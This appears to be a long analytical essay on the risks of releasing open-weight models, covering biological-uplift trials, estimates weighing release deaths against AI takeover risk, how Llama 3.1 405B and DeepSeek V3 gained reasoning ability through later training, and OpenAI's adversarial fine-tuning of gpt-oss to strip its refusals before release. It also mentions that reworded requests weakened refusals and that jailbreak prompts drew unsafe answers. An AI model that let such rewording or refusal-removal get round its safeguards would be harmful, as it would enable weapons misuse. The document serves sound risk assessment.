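However, the participants were answering test questions, many of which could have come from an ordinary researcher. A closed model would be more likely to refuse a request that was clearly about a weapon. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 regularly steered users away from dangerous details, although rewording a request sometimes weakened its refusals. As closed models get better at refusing, an open model without safeguards becomes more valuable to an attacker, even if its abilities stay the same.

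### How experts interpreted the evidence

Before the laboratory trial was published, RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, using examples, that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The trial does not refute this, because its participants were novices with limited time, but it shows that good advice from a model may not lead to success in the laboratory.

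In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's result. The median prediction was that 12% of people without models and 27% of people with them would complete the core tasks. The virologists were the furthest off, with median predictions of 30% and 40%. Their knowledge of the work did not help them predict how novices would do, but the groups were too small to prove that virologists are worse at such predictions.

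Parry and colleagues also asked respondents how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after respondents learned the trial's result. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. They therefore thought a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, which fits the view that other ingredients also limit attackers.

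### Weighing expected deaths against larger risks

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) tries to weigh the deaths that a release might cause against its benefits. It sets the threshold at a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, make and use weapons of mass destruction. Biological weapons are the main concern. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability.

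The author estimates that releasing such models with open weights would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world where only well-guarded closed models had the ability. Most of this expected toll comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author says killed about 30 million people. The author puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives an expected toll of 30,000, so reaching 100,000 requires a chance of about 0.33% or some pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

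The author valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The author doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large, but thought there was about a 30% chance of an AI takeover and expected AI to kill about 20% of humanity on average. Open weights could reduce this larger danger by helping outside researchers study AI safety and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

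The author thought these benefits probably outweighed the deaths because the expected toll of a takeover is far larger. 20% of the world's roughly eight billion people is 1.6 billion, so reducing that toll by one part in 16,000 would save as many people as a year of open release would kill. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether open weights make a takeover more or less likely, which the author does not try to calculate.

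One commenter questioned the benefit to safety research, having found little sign that safety researchers used DeepSeek's largest open models. The commenter said they mostly worked with much smaller models, which would take longer to become dangerous. If so, developers could keep their largest models closed without losing much safety research. Someone replied that researchers did use a Llama model with 70 billion weights and would probably move to larger ones. Another commenter worried that open weights would give near-frontier abilities to more actors, such as North Korea, and so increase the larger danger.

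The author did not campaign for releasing such models, but thought people worried about a takeover should not campaign against their release. The post names several developments that would make release a bad idea, including models that make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times faster or can survive and copy themselves without human help. Releasing models that greatly speed up research on new biological weapons would probably also be harmful. The case for openness would be weaker if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, or if the world seemed likely to handle the risk of a takeover well.

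Other evidence could change the estimate of deaths. The author thought better screening of DNA orders could eliminate most of the risk from models just above the threshold, and that removing virology from the training data might cut it by a factor of two or three. The author also saw perhaps a 35% chance that o3 was already above the threshold if people used it skilfully. Participants in the laboratory trial had access to o3, so their results are some evidence that it was not above the threshold, but they may not have used it well enough for the results to be conclusive.

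### Ngo's case for keeping a gap

In a 2024 thread, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued for a strong presumption in favour of open source, because it had driven technical progress for decades and was valuable for AI safety research. But he worried that attackers would eventually gain a large advantage over defenders. He expected AI to speed up science and lead to many new weapons of mass destruction. He thought people might be able to protect infrastructure, but human bodies would remain about as vulnerable as they are now.

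Ngo thought people could easily worry too much about terrorists, and that a more central risk was a state like North Korea becoming able to kill billions. A state may already have laboratories, materials and trained staff, so expert knowledge could be the main thing it lacks. Trials with novices provide little evidence about how much a model would help such a state.

Ngo ideally wanted open models to stay a year or two behind the frontier, to give the world time to prepare for serious risks. He thought they already were in 2024. If open models seemed likely to catch up, he favoured a mandatory period in which defenders could use a new model, perhaps through a paid service, before its weights were released. *Thoughts on open source AI* proposed a similar plan without a time limit. Ngo wanted a fixed period because he feared that bureaucracy and special interests would otherwise delay releases.

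The gap has since become shorter than Ngo wanted. Casper and colleagues estimate it at six to twelve months, which strengthens his case for a mandatory waiting period. Evidence that vaccines and other defences could keep up with new pathogens would weaken his case, because his long-run worry depends on attackers outpacing defenders.

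## Llama 3.1 405B: what followed the first open GPT-4-class weights

On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 on most standard tests. People on LessWrong had argued about such a release four months earlier, when there were no results to cite. Developers have now had more than two years to build on the weights or build systems without them.

### The model and Meta's reasons for releasing it

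Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, almost 50 times as many as the largest Llama 2. Meta deliberately kept the design ordinary. It chose a dense transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, over a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It also avoided complex reinforcement learning in post-training because it considered such methods less stable and harder to scale.

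The table shows some of the percentage scores Meta published. The GPT-4 version is from January 2024, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the best closed models when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
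| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found Meta's choice of tests odd. Based on early users' reports, he judged the model slightly worse in practice than GPT-4o and Claude. He expected people to use it mainly for training other models.

Meta hoped the release would lead to a lot of new research. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also had commercial reasons. He did not want Meta to depend on another company's AI, and he expected open models to become the standard, as the free operating system Linux had. He argued that wide scrutiny would make open models safer, and that China would steal closed ones anyway. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that a thief keeps a stolen model secret, while a release gives it to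 everyone.

Meta also changed its licence. Willison noted that developers could now use the outputs of Llama models to improve other models, which earlier licences had forbidden. Researchers had mostly ignored the ban, so the change's main effect was to remove a legal doubt.

### Nesov's warning

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The mathematician Terence Tao compared working with it to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He thought earlier models were closer to an incompetent one.

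Two days after OpenAI announced o1, Vladimir Nesov (2024) argued on LessWrong, in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, that it was a reason to reassess models already released. Open GPT-4-level models such as Llama 3.1 405B had not seemed capable of dangerous thinking, but o1 showed that post-training could draw long, useful reasoning out of a model of about that level. If others learned to do this cheaply, they could apply it to weights they had already downloaded, and the models would prove more capable than they had seemed. Nesov called this gap between a model's visible and possible ability an overhang.

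Nesov was unsure how soon it would happen. OpenAI might have needed a lot of human-labelled data, which is slow to collect. But the program AlphaZero had become superhuman at chess and Go by playing only against itself. He thought the next generation of chatbots might be good enough to do the labelling, so that post-training would need little more than compute.

His main worry was timing. He expected Meta to release a much larger model, Llama 4, the following year, with about 13 times the training compute of the 405B model. In the comments, Nesov explained that outside evaluators would test such a model without o1-style training, because they wouldn't yet know how to do it, and might find it safe. If the method became public a few months later, the same weights would cross thresholds that they had been below in the tests.

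Another commenter thought the problem was wider, because later additions such as a memory for past events or other ways of learning continuously could also make a released model more dangerous. Someone else objected that models degenerate when trained on machine-written text. Nesov replied that this doesn't seem to happen if developers keep the original human data in the training set.

OpenAI had not published how it built o1, so Nesov was inferring that it was based on a GPT-4-level model. A Chinese company provided a clearer test within four months.

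### How DeepSeek turned V3 into R1

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model meant to rival GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. It has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero. It gave the V3 base model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check, and no human examples of how to reason. For each problem, training went as follows:

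1. The model wrote 16 answers.
2. A program gave each answer a reward, with equal weight on being correct and on following the required format. To check correctness, it compared the final result with the known one in mathematics and ran the code on test cases in programming.
3. The algorithm compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group, using A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the answer's reward.
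4. It then adjusted the weights to make answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely, within limits on how far the model could change at once.

Ignoring format, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm doesn't need labels showing which reasoning steps were good, because steps that tend to lead to right answers become more common over many problems.

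DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each. The model's average score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each problem 16 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Some of the improvement therefore came from using more compute on each answer.

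R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the final R1 in four further stages. The table gives percentage scores on AIME and an instruction-following test after each stage.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable reasoning | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 74.0 | 72.0 |
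| Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems and on general helpfulness and safety | 79.8 | 83.3 |

The later stages made the model much more pleasant to use but barely improved on R1-Zero's mathematics. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains why DeepSeek left the general rewards until last. Another neural network assigned those rewards, and a model can learn to exploit its judgement, so DeepSeek first trained the model to reason using rewards that were harder to exploit.

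Events thus confirmed the core of Nesov's argument sooner than he expected. A GPT-4-class base model was enough, and simple checking programs did most of what he had thought might require human labellers or better chatbots.

### Passing the reasoning on to smaller models

DeepSeek also used R1 to train other models. It fine-tuned several smaller Llama models, and Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. These models learned by imitating complete solutions instead of discovering the reasoning by trial and error.

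Nvidia later tested some of these models for *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, while the version trained on R1's outputs scored 50.4%. Training on R1's outputs raised the score of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights from 25.8% to 70.0%. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights reached 55.6% after the same training.

Meta's 405B model scored 20.0% on that test, so a model with a fiftieth as many weights could overtake it at competition mathematics once someone trained it on good examples of reasoning. The 8-billion-weight model also beat the 405B model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by 49.0% to 43.4%. For these tests, the scarce ingredient in late 2024 was reasoning data rather than a very large set of weights, and DeepSeek's release of R1 let anyone produce such data.

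### What Nvidia built from the 405B weights

Several developers trained new models from the 405B weights, including Nous Research's Hermes 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 405B. The best-documented case is Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B (Ultra), which Nvidia described in *Llama-Nemotron*.

Nvidia first made the model smaller. For each layer, it trained a set of less compute-intensive replacements to imitate the original, some with narrower components and some without attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer relate tokens to one another. A program then picked the combination that kept the most quality while meeting speed and memory requirements. The result had 253 billion weights and ran on a single machine with eight H100 chips.

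To repair the damage, Nvidia trained the smaller model to imitate a teacher model on 65 billion tokens, then on another 88 billion tokens of ordinary pre-training data. The two stages together used about 1% as many tokens as Meta had used. The repaired model was slightly worse than the original on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but scored 80.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, against the original's 69.6%.

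Nvidia then fine-tuned the model on machine-written solutions, with R1 as the main source for reasoning. Next, it used reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, mainly in science. It discarded problems that a smaller model solved at least three-quarters of the time, and moved gradually from easier to harder ones. A short final stage trained the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The table gives the percentage scores.

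| Model | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43.4 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Ultra after fine-tuning on other models' solutions | 66.4 | 74.6 | 60.4 |
| Ultra, finished | 76.0 | 80.8 | 72.5 |
| Ultra, finished, with reasoning switched off | 56.6 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 79.8 | 70.0 |

The AIME 2025 column is the most informative about mathematics because the models were unlikely to have seen such new problems in training. But each year's test has only 30 problems, so a difference of two or three points means little. In April 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Ultra the most intelligent open model.

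Nvidia's reinforcement learning on reasoning took about 140,000 H100 hours, or roughly ten days on the 576 chips it used. At an assumed rental price of $2 per H100 hour, that would cost about $280,000. Meta's original training run took 30.84 million H100 hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), so this stage used less than 0.5% as many. These figures leave out Nvidia's other stages and the cost of developing R1.

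### Whether reasoning training adds ability or brings it out

Nesov distinguished between training that elicits an ability the base model already has and heavier training that instills a new one. If training only elicits existing abilities, a thorough enough test of the base model could reveal the danger before release, but if it instills new ones, the danger also depends on training that nobody has done yet.

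Giving the base model many attempts at a problem can help show whether further training added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. If the model solves the problem with probability p each time, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.02, it will usually fail on a single attempt but has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. If training then makes the model succeed on most first attempts, it has made a rare success common but has not necessarily given the model a kind of solution it could never have found before.

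Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems when both had many attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made the models favor solutions they could already produce, and even made some of the rarer ones harder to produce. Distillation, by contrast, could teach a student model new ways of reasoning.

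*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), also from Nvidia, found an exception. After much longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks, a small model solved some problems that its starting version had failed on every attempt.

The two results are compatible, and the formula for A helps explain why. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, none earns a reward for correctness, and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. When p is 0.02, at least one of the 16 is right only about 28% of the time. Reinforcement learning has to start from problems the model sometimes solves. But as the model gets better at those, it can begin to solve harder ones, so a long training run with gradually harder tasks can teach it to solve problems the base model could not.

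DeepSeek's own explanation of R1 leans towards elicitation. *DeepSeek-R1* states that pre-trained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning". V3's training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, which helped the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. DeepSeek also acknowledged that some web pages in the data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have gained some knowledge from those models indirectly. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no human examples, but its base model had already been trained on many worked solutions.

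The distinction matters less than it first appears when deciding whether to release weights. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer. Training that makes it succeed most of the time gives everyone else a practical ability they lacked.

### Whether later models needed these weights

The 405B weights were not necessary for the advanced models that followed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained their own models, and OpenAI announced o1 only seven weeks after Meta's release. The main open-weight developers also trained their own. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models lists eleven releases between Llama 3.1 and August 2026, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.AI and OpenAI, and none of them was a version of Llama.

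The two companies that knew the 405B model best also moved to other designs. Meta built Llama 4 as a mixture of experts, according to the survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an Nvidia model that combines a mixture of experts with Mamba, an alternative to the transformer's attention. Developers can't simply copy a dense transformer's weights into a network with such a different structure.

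DeepSeek probably gained little from Meta's weights. It had already released V2, the predecessor of V3, in May 2024. Meta also learned from DeepSeek, since *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* credits earlier DeepSeek work for the approach Meta used to find web pages about code and mathematics. DeepSeek reports that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. That is about an eleventh of Meta's chip hours, though *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

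Withholding the model would also have delayed open GPT-4-class weights by at most five months, because V3 came out in December 2024. The delay might have been even shorter, because the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2, a smaller competitor, the day after Meta's release. Its licence allowed only research, but that would not have stopped a criminal.

### Whether the weights sped others up

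Nvidia benefited most clearly, turning Meta's weights into a leading open reasoning model within nine months without paying for a training run of 30 million chip hours. But by the time Nvidia could learn from DeepSeek's R1, it could also have started from DeepSeek's open weights. The advantage of using Llama was that the compressed version fitted on cheaper hardware than R1 and scored somewhat higher on GPQA.

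Nvidia also made a smaller, 49-billion-weight model from Llama 3.3 70B, without the reinforcement learning on reasoning that it used for Ultra. The finished model scored 66.7% on GPQA-Diamond and 60.0% on AIME 2025. Ultra had almost the same scores before its reinforcement learning, so the larger weights showed little advantage on these tests until that stage. Nvidia did not try the stage on the smaller model, partly because early experiments suggested that reinforcement learning works less well than distillation for small models. It is therefore unclear how much reinforcement learning could have improved the model made from the 70-billion-weight Llama.

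The 405B model also helped indirectly, because Meta used it to improve its smaller models, which were the ones most people could afford to run and fine-tune. DeepSeek trained two of the Llama models on R1's outputs. This made reasoning models cheaper and more widely available, but Qwen models worked just as well in the same experiment.

Mowshowitz had feared that the release would mainly help America's rivals catch up. The public evidence for this is weak. Some help may have gone unrecorded, because a developer can train on another model's outputs without disclosing it. But the Chinese model that did most to close the gap used a different design and far less compute, and its developers could have learned more from Meta's published methods than from the weights. Arthur Breitman, whom Mowshowitz quoted in July 2024, had no doubt that China could produce a model like Llama 3.1 by itself.

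On this evidence, the weights saved some followers money and perhaps a few months, but had little effect on the frontier. Nobody has measured the savings, which would require knowing what Nvidia and many smaller users would have done without the weights.

### Whether the weights held unseen ability

Nesov was most clearly right about this. The 405B model solved none of the AIME 2025 problems in Nvidia's test, but a model made from its weights solved nearly three-quarters of them. Anyone who had judged the weights by the original model's scores would have greatly underestimated what could be made from them.

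Not all of that ability was already in the released weights, though. Nvidia added new pre-training data, R1's solutions and its own reinforcement learning, and let the finished model write much longer answers. R1's solutions may have taught the model new methods. They had a similar effect on a model with 8 billion weights, so the result doesn't show that the 405B model was unusual. The later reinforcement learning is better evidence that the larger model itself contributed something, because it raised Ultra's GPQA score above R1's, which training on R1's solutions had not done.

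It is less clear that any of this was dangerous. Nesov was concerned about dangerous thinking, but the scores are for mathematics, science questions and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* does warn that better reasoning can make harmful plans more workable. DeepSeek also tested its models with prompts designed to trick them into breaking their rules. Without outside filters, V3 gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of these prompts and R1 to 85.9%. This difference is better evidence of the models' willingness to give unsafe answers than of their skill.

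The scenario Nesov feared most did not happen with Llama 4. Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek published its method, so evaluators had a chance to try the method before the release. The very large version, Behemoth, was still in training when Meta announced the others.

### What people could have known in July 2024

Meta's tests before release found that the 405B model gave no significant help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was safe but thought the tests did not prove it. He argued that testers should have had a version without safeguards and been able to improve it with fine-tuning and scaffolding. He relied instead on experience with other models of the same class and wrote that "4-level models are essentially safe no matter what".

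That rule assumed that a model's class was a fixed property of its weights. The assumption had some support, since OpenAI had found in 2023 that post-training left GPT-4's average exam results unchanged. But there were reasons to doubt it. Researchers had known since 2022 that models answer better when they write out their reasoning. In February 2024, five months before Meta's release, DeepSeek had published the group-comparison algorithm it later used for R1, in a paper on a small mathematics model. Meta itself had said it chose not to pursue reinforcement learning further.

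A careful evaluator could therefore have listed reinforcement learning on checkable problems as a possible source of large gains, but estimating the size of those gains would have been much harder. R1's solutions did not exist yet, and a cheap trial on a small model might have been discouraging, since both DeepSeek and Nvidia found that small models gain less from this kind of training. The effect, like the transformer's advantage over older networks, was easiest to see at a scale few people could afford.

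Meta could have run a trial as large as Nvidia's by adding less than half a percent to the chip hours it had already used, although its engineers would first have had to make the method work on a model of that size. OpenAI was in a better position to warn others, because it was already developing o1 when Meta published the weights, but it had a commercial reason to keep the method secret. The people who knew most about what the 405B model could be trained to do thus worked for a competitor, and outside evaluators had no access to what they knew.

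## OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger model has 117 billion weights but uses about 5 billion for each token, and it runs on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. On most standard tests it came close to o4-mini, a closed model OpenAI was selling at the time.

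When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, outside evaluators did not know the training method that later made it much more capable. OpenAI already knew how to train its own reasoning models, and it used that knowledge to test gpt-oss before publishing the weights. Wallace and colleagues trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate how capable an adversary could make it. They thought it was a mistake to judge an open-weight model by how often the released version refuses harmful requests.

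Other groups have since adopted the idea. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider malicious fine-tuning, and Tse and colleagues call such tests necessary before release.

### How OpenAI played the adversary

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary who understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and can spend at least $1 million on computing. This adversary could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. But the budget is generous for fine-tuning, since it is more than three times the estimated cost of Nvidia's reinforcement learning on the compressed Llama model.

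The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They did not train a version for AI research, the third area in which OpenAI tracks severe risks, because gpt-oss was far from the level of concern there and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that. OpenAI described the training only in outline and did not release the altered weights.

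OpenAI compared the results with those of its closed model o3 and three leading open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what someone might get from a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful question into harmless parts.

### What the altered models could do

The table shows how the biology version did on OpenAI's four tests. The expert scores are reference points that OpenAI set differently for each test.

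| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | About one point apart | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
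| Finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above all three |

The model easily beat the experts at written answers but did worse than they did at finding mistakes in procedures, even though the researchers had given it extra training on that task. Taking the most common of many answers to the same question did not help.

SecureBio ran four further tests. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also set longer tasks and had people probe the model by hand. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the altered model was less reliable and less thorough than o3 in this wider assessment. The claim that gpt-oss stayed below o3 is therefore fair overall, but the two were level on some tests.

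Even OpenAI's own accounts differ about practical know-how. Wallace and colleagues write that the altered model beat o3 by one point, while the model card, which used a slightly later version of gpt-oss, puts o3 first. Zhang, in the June 2026 paper on profiling attackers, reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below o3. A gap of one point either way is too small to matter. More seriously, Zhang reports OpenAI's conclusion that the release could add new biological capabilities but leaves out the rest of the sentence, which says the release would not significantly advance the frontier. Zhang also cites the test of practical know-how, where gpt-oss nearly matched o3, but not the tests on finding mistakes in procedures, where it was weaker. These omissions make the study seem more alarming than it was.

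The cybersecurity training achieved very little. On professional-level exercises, in which a model must break into a program or website to find a hidden piece of text, the altered gpt-oss scored 3 points below o3. No model completed an attack unaided in any of five simulated computer networks. Supervised training on successful solutions and letting the model choose among several possible next steps did not bring gpt-oss up to o3's level either.

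An attacker can also keep trying. The usual formula for the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success on a single attempt, is correct only if the attempts are independent, but a model often fails in the same way each time. Wallace and colleagues replaced k with kᵅ to allow for this and fitted the curve to their results. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching published code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably could not.

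### How the comparisons supported release

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is "High" if it would significantly increase existing ways of causing severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so the altered gpt-oss would also be below High if it was generally no better than o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group accepted that it was below High in both biology and cybersecurity.

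OpenAI also examined whether the release would give users of open-weight models much more biological capability. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without advancing the frontier much, and these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

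The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, described this as an absolute threshold combined with a relative one. He thought it was the right rule for a company that had chosen to release model weights, if different answers would really have stopped the release.

The absolute judgement depends heavily on whether OpenAI classified o3 correctly. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, described o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had exceeded the expert score on all but one of the four biology tests OpenAI used for it. The exception was a 108-question test of finding mistakes in published procedures, and the classification therefore depended heavily on that test. In July 2025, OpenAI had treated another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the threshold was not far above o3.

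METR asked OpenAI to give clear criteria for High and justify them. OpenAI replied that it decides by a holistic process, and later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, which it did not share. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, but not how far either model was from the threshold for High. The later laboratory trial, in which novices could use o3, gives OpenAI's classification some support but was not conclusive.

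The relative judgement would hold even if o3 and every leading open-weight model were above the High threshold, so it could not justify the release on its own.

### What the tests could have missed

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real adversary might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Their training sets were fairly small and had gaps. For instance, the hacking exercises covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers had gotten better results by dividing an attack among several cooperating agents. They also did not add back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

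The researchers compared a retrained gpt-oss with other open-weight models that they had neither retrained nor given the same tools, so they underestimated what an adversary could get from the other models. This made gpt-oss's lead look larger than it was, which favours caution about gpt-oss. The researchers also didn't measure the worst case for R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3, which people could already download.

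Some scores were uncertain by several points, and the researchers used scores as their only measure of how much a model adds to risk. Two models with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to run or how often they make things up. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b, without internet access, gave wrong answers 78% of the time on a set of short factual questions. An expert might notice such errors, but a novice could waste weeks because of them. But gpt-oss is small enough to run on one chip, which makes it more practical for an attacker than a larger model with the same scores.

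The baseline also changed during the tests. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. This made the release look less significant than it would have a few weeks earlier, although gpt-oss itself was no more or less dangerous.

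Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push the frontier to High or beyond without any single release making a clear jump, so developers should also consider absolute risk. They expect that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach High. Safe release would then require stronger defences in society and new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

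### Whether a test at release can allow for later methods

OpenAI's test accounted for later progress better than Meta's had. It used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, so it covered attackers who might learn those methods over the following months or years. Unlike Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss had also been through extensive reinforcement learning before its release. That left less ability for more such training to create or bring out, and Wallace and colleagues expected further training to produce only targeted gains.

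The test could not cover methods that nobody had invented yet, and the cybersecurity results show why they could matter. Most of the model's failures had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. A later method that made models more persistent and better organised could make gpt-oss a better hacker without any training on hacking. OpenAI's best methods in August 2025 did not fix these faults, but that is weak evidence about whether methods available in 2027 could.

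OpenAI also limited the kind of adversary it considered. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model on a large scale for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker with no money could download them, but OpenAI excluded this case from its scope.

If retesting shows that a released model has become dangerous, Tse and colleagues recommend that the rest of society respond, including hosting platforms and the companies that supply DNA. Retesting gpt-oss could at least give them some warning. The other protection is to leave a wide enough margin between a model's test results and the danger threshold before releasing it. OpenAI has not published its thresholds, so nobody outside the company can tell how wide its margin was.

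### Objections from both sides

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel accept that OpenAI's approach may seem sensible, but object that it relies on "a moving target" and the company's internal framework, with no external oversight. Within weeks, they write, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Each of these models can become part of the baseline for the next developer's decision. They want shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models, and possibly access to weights only for verified users.

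Their point about oversight is right about the release decision but too strong about the tests, because METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the testing method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them. For example, it added training on finding mistakes in procedures and built a new test from procedures that are not available online.

However, OpenAI set narrow terms for the review. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether to release the weights, and the reviewers had no power to stop the release. A confidentiality agreement also gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but did not change its conclusions.

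Ben Brooks made nearly the opposite complaint in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He noted that OpenAI had approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. Meta had delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future models closed. Brooks saw the companies converging on a rule that open models must stay behind the frontier, which would leave everyone else renting the best AI from a few firms. He wanted developers to be free to release powerful open models by default, with restrictions only where there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce.

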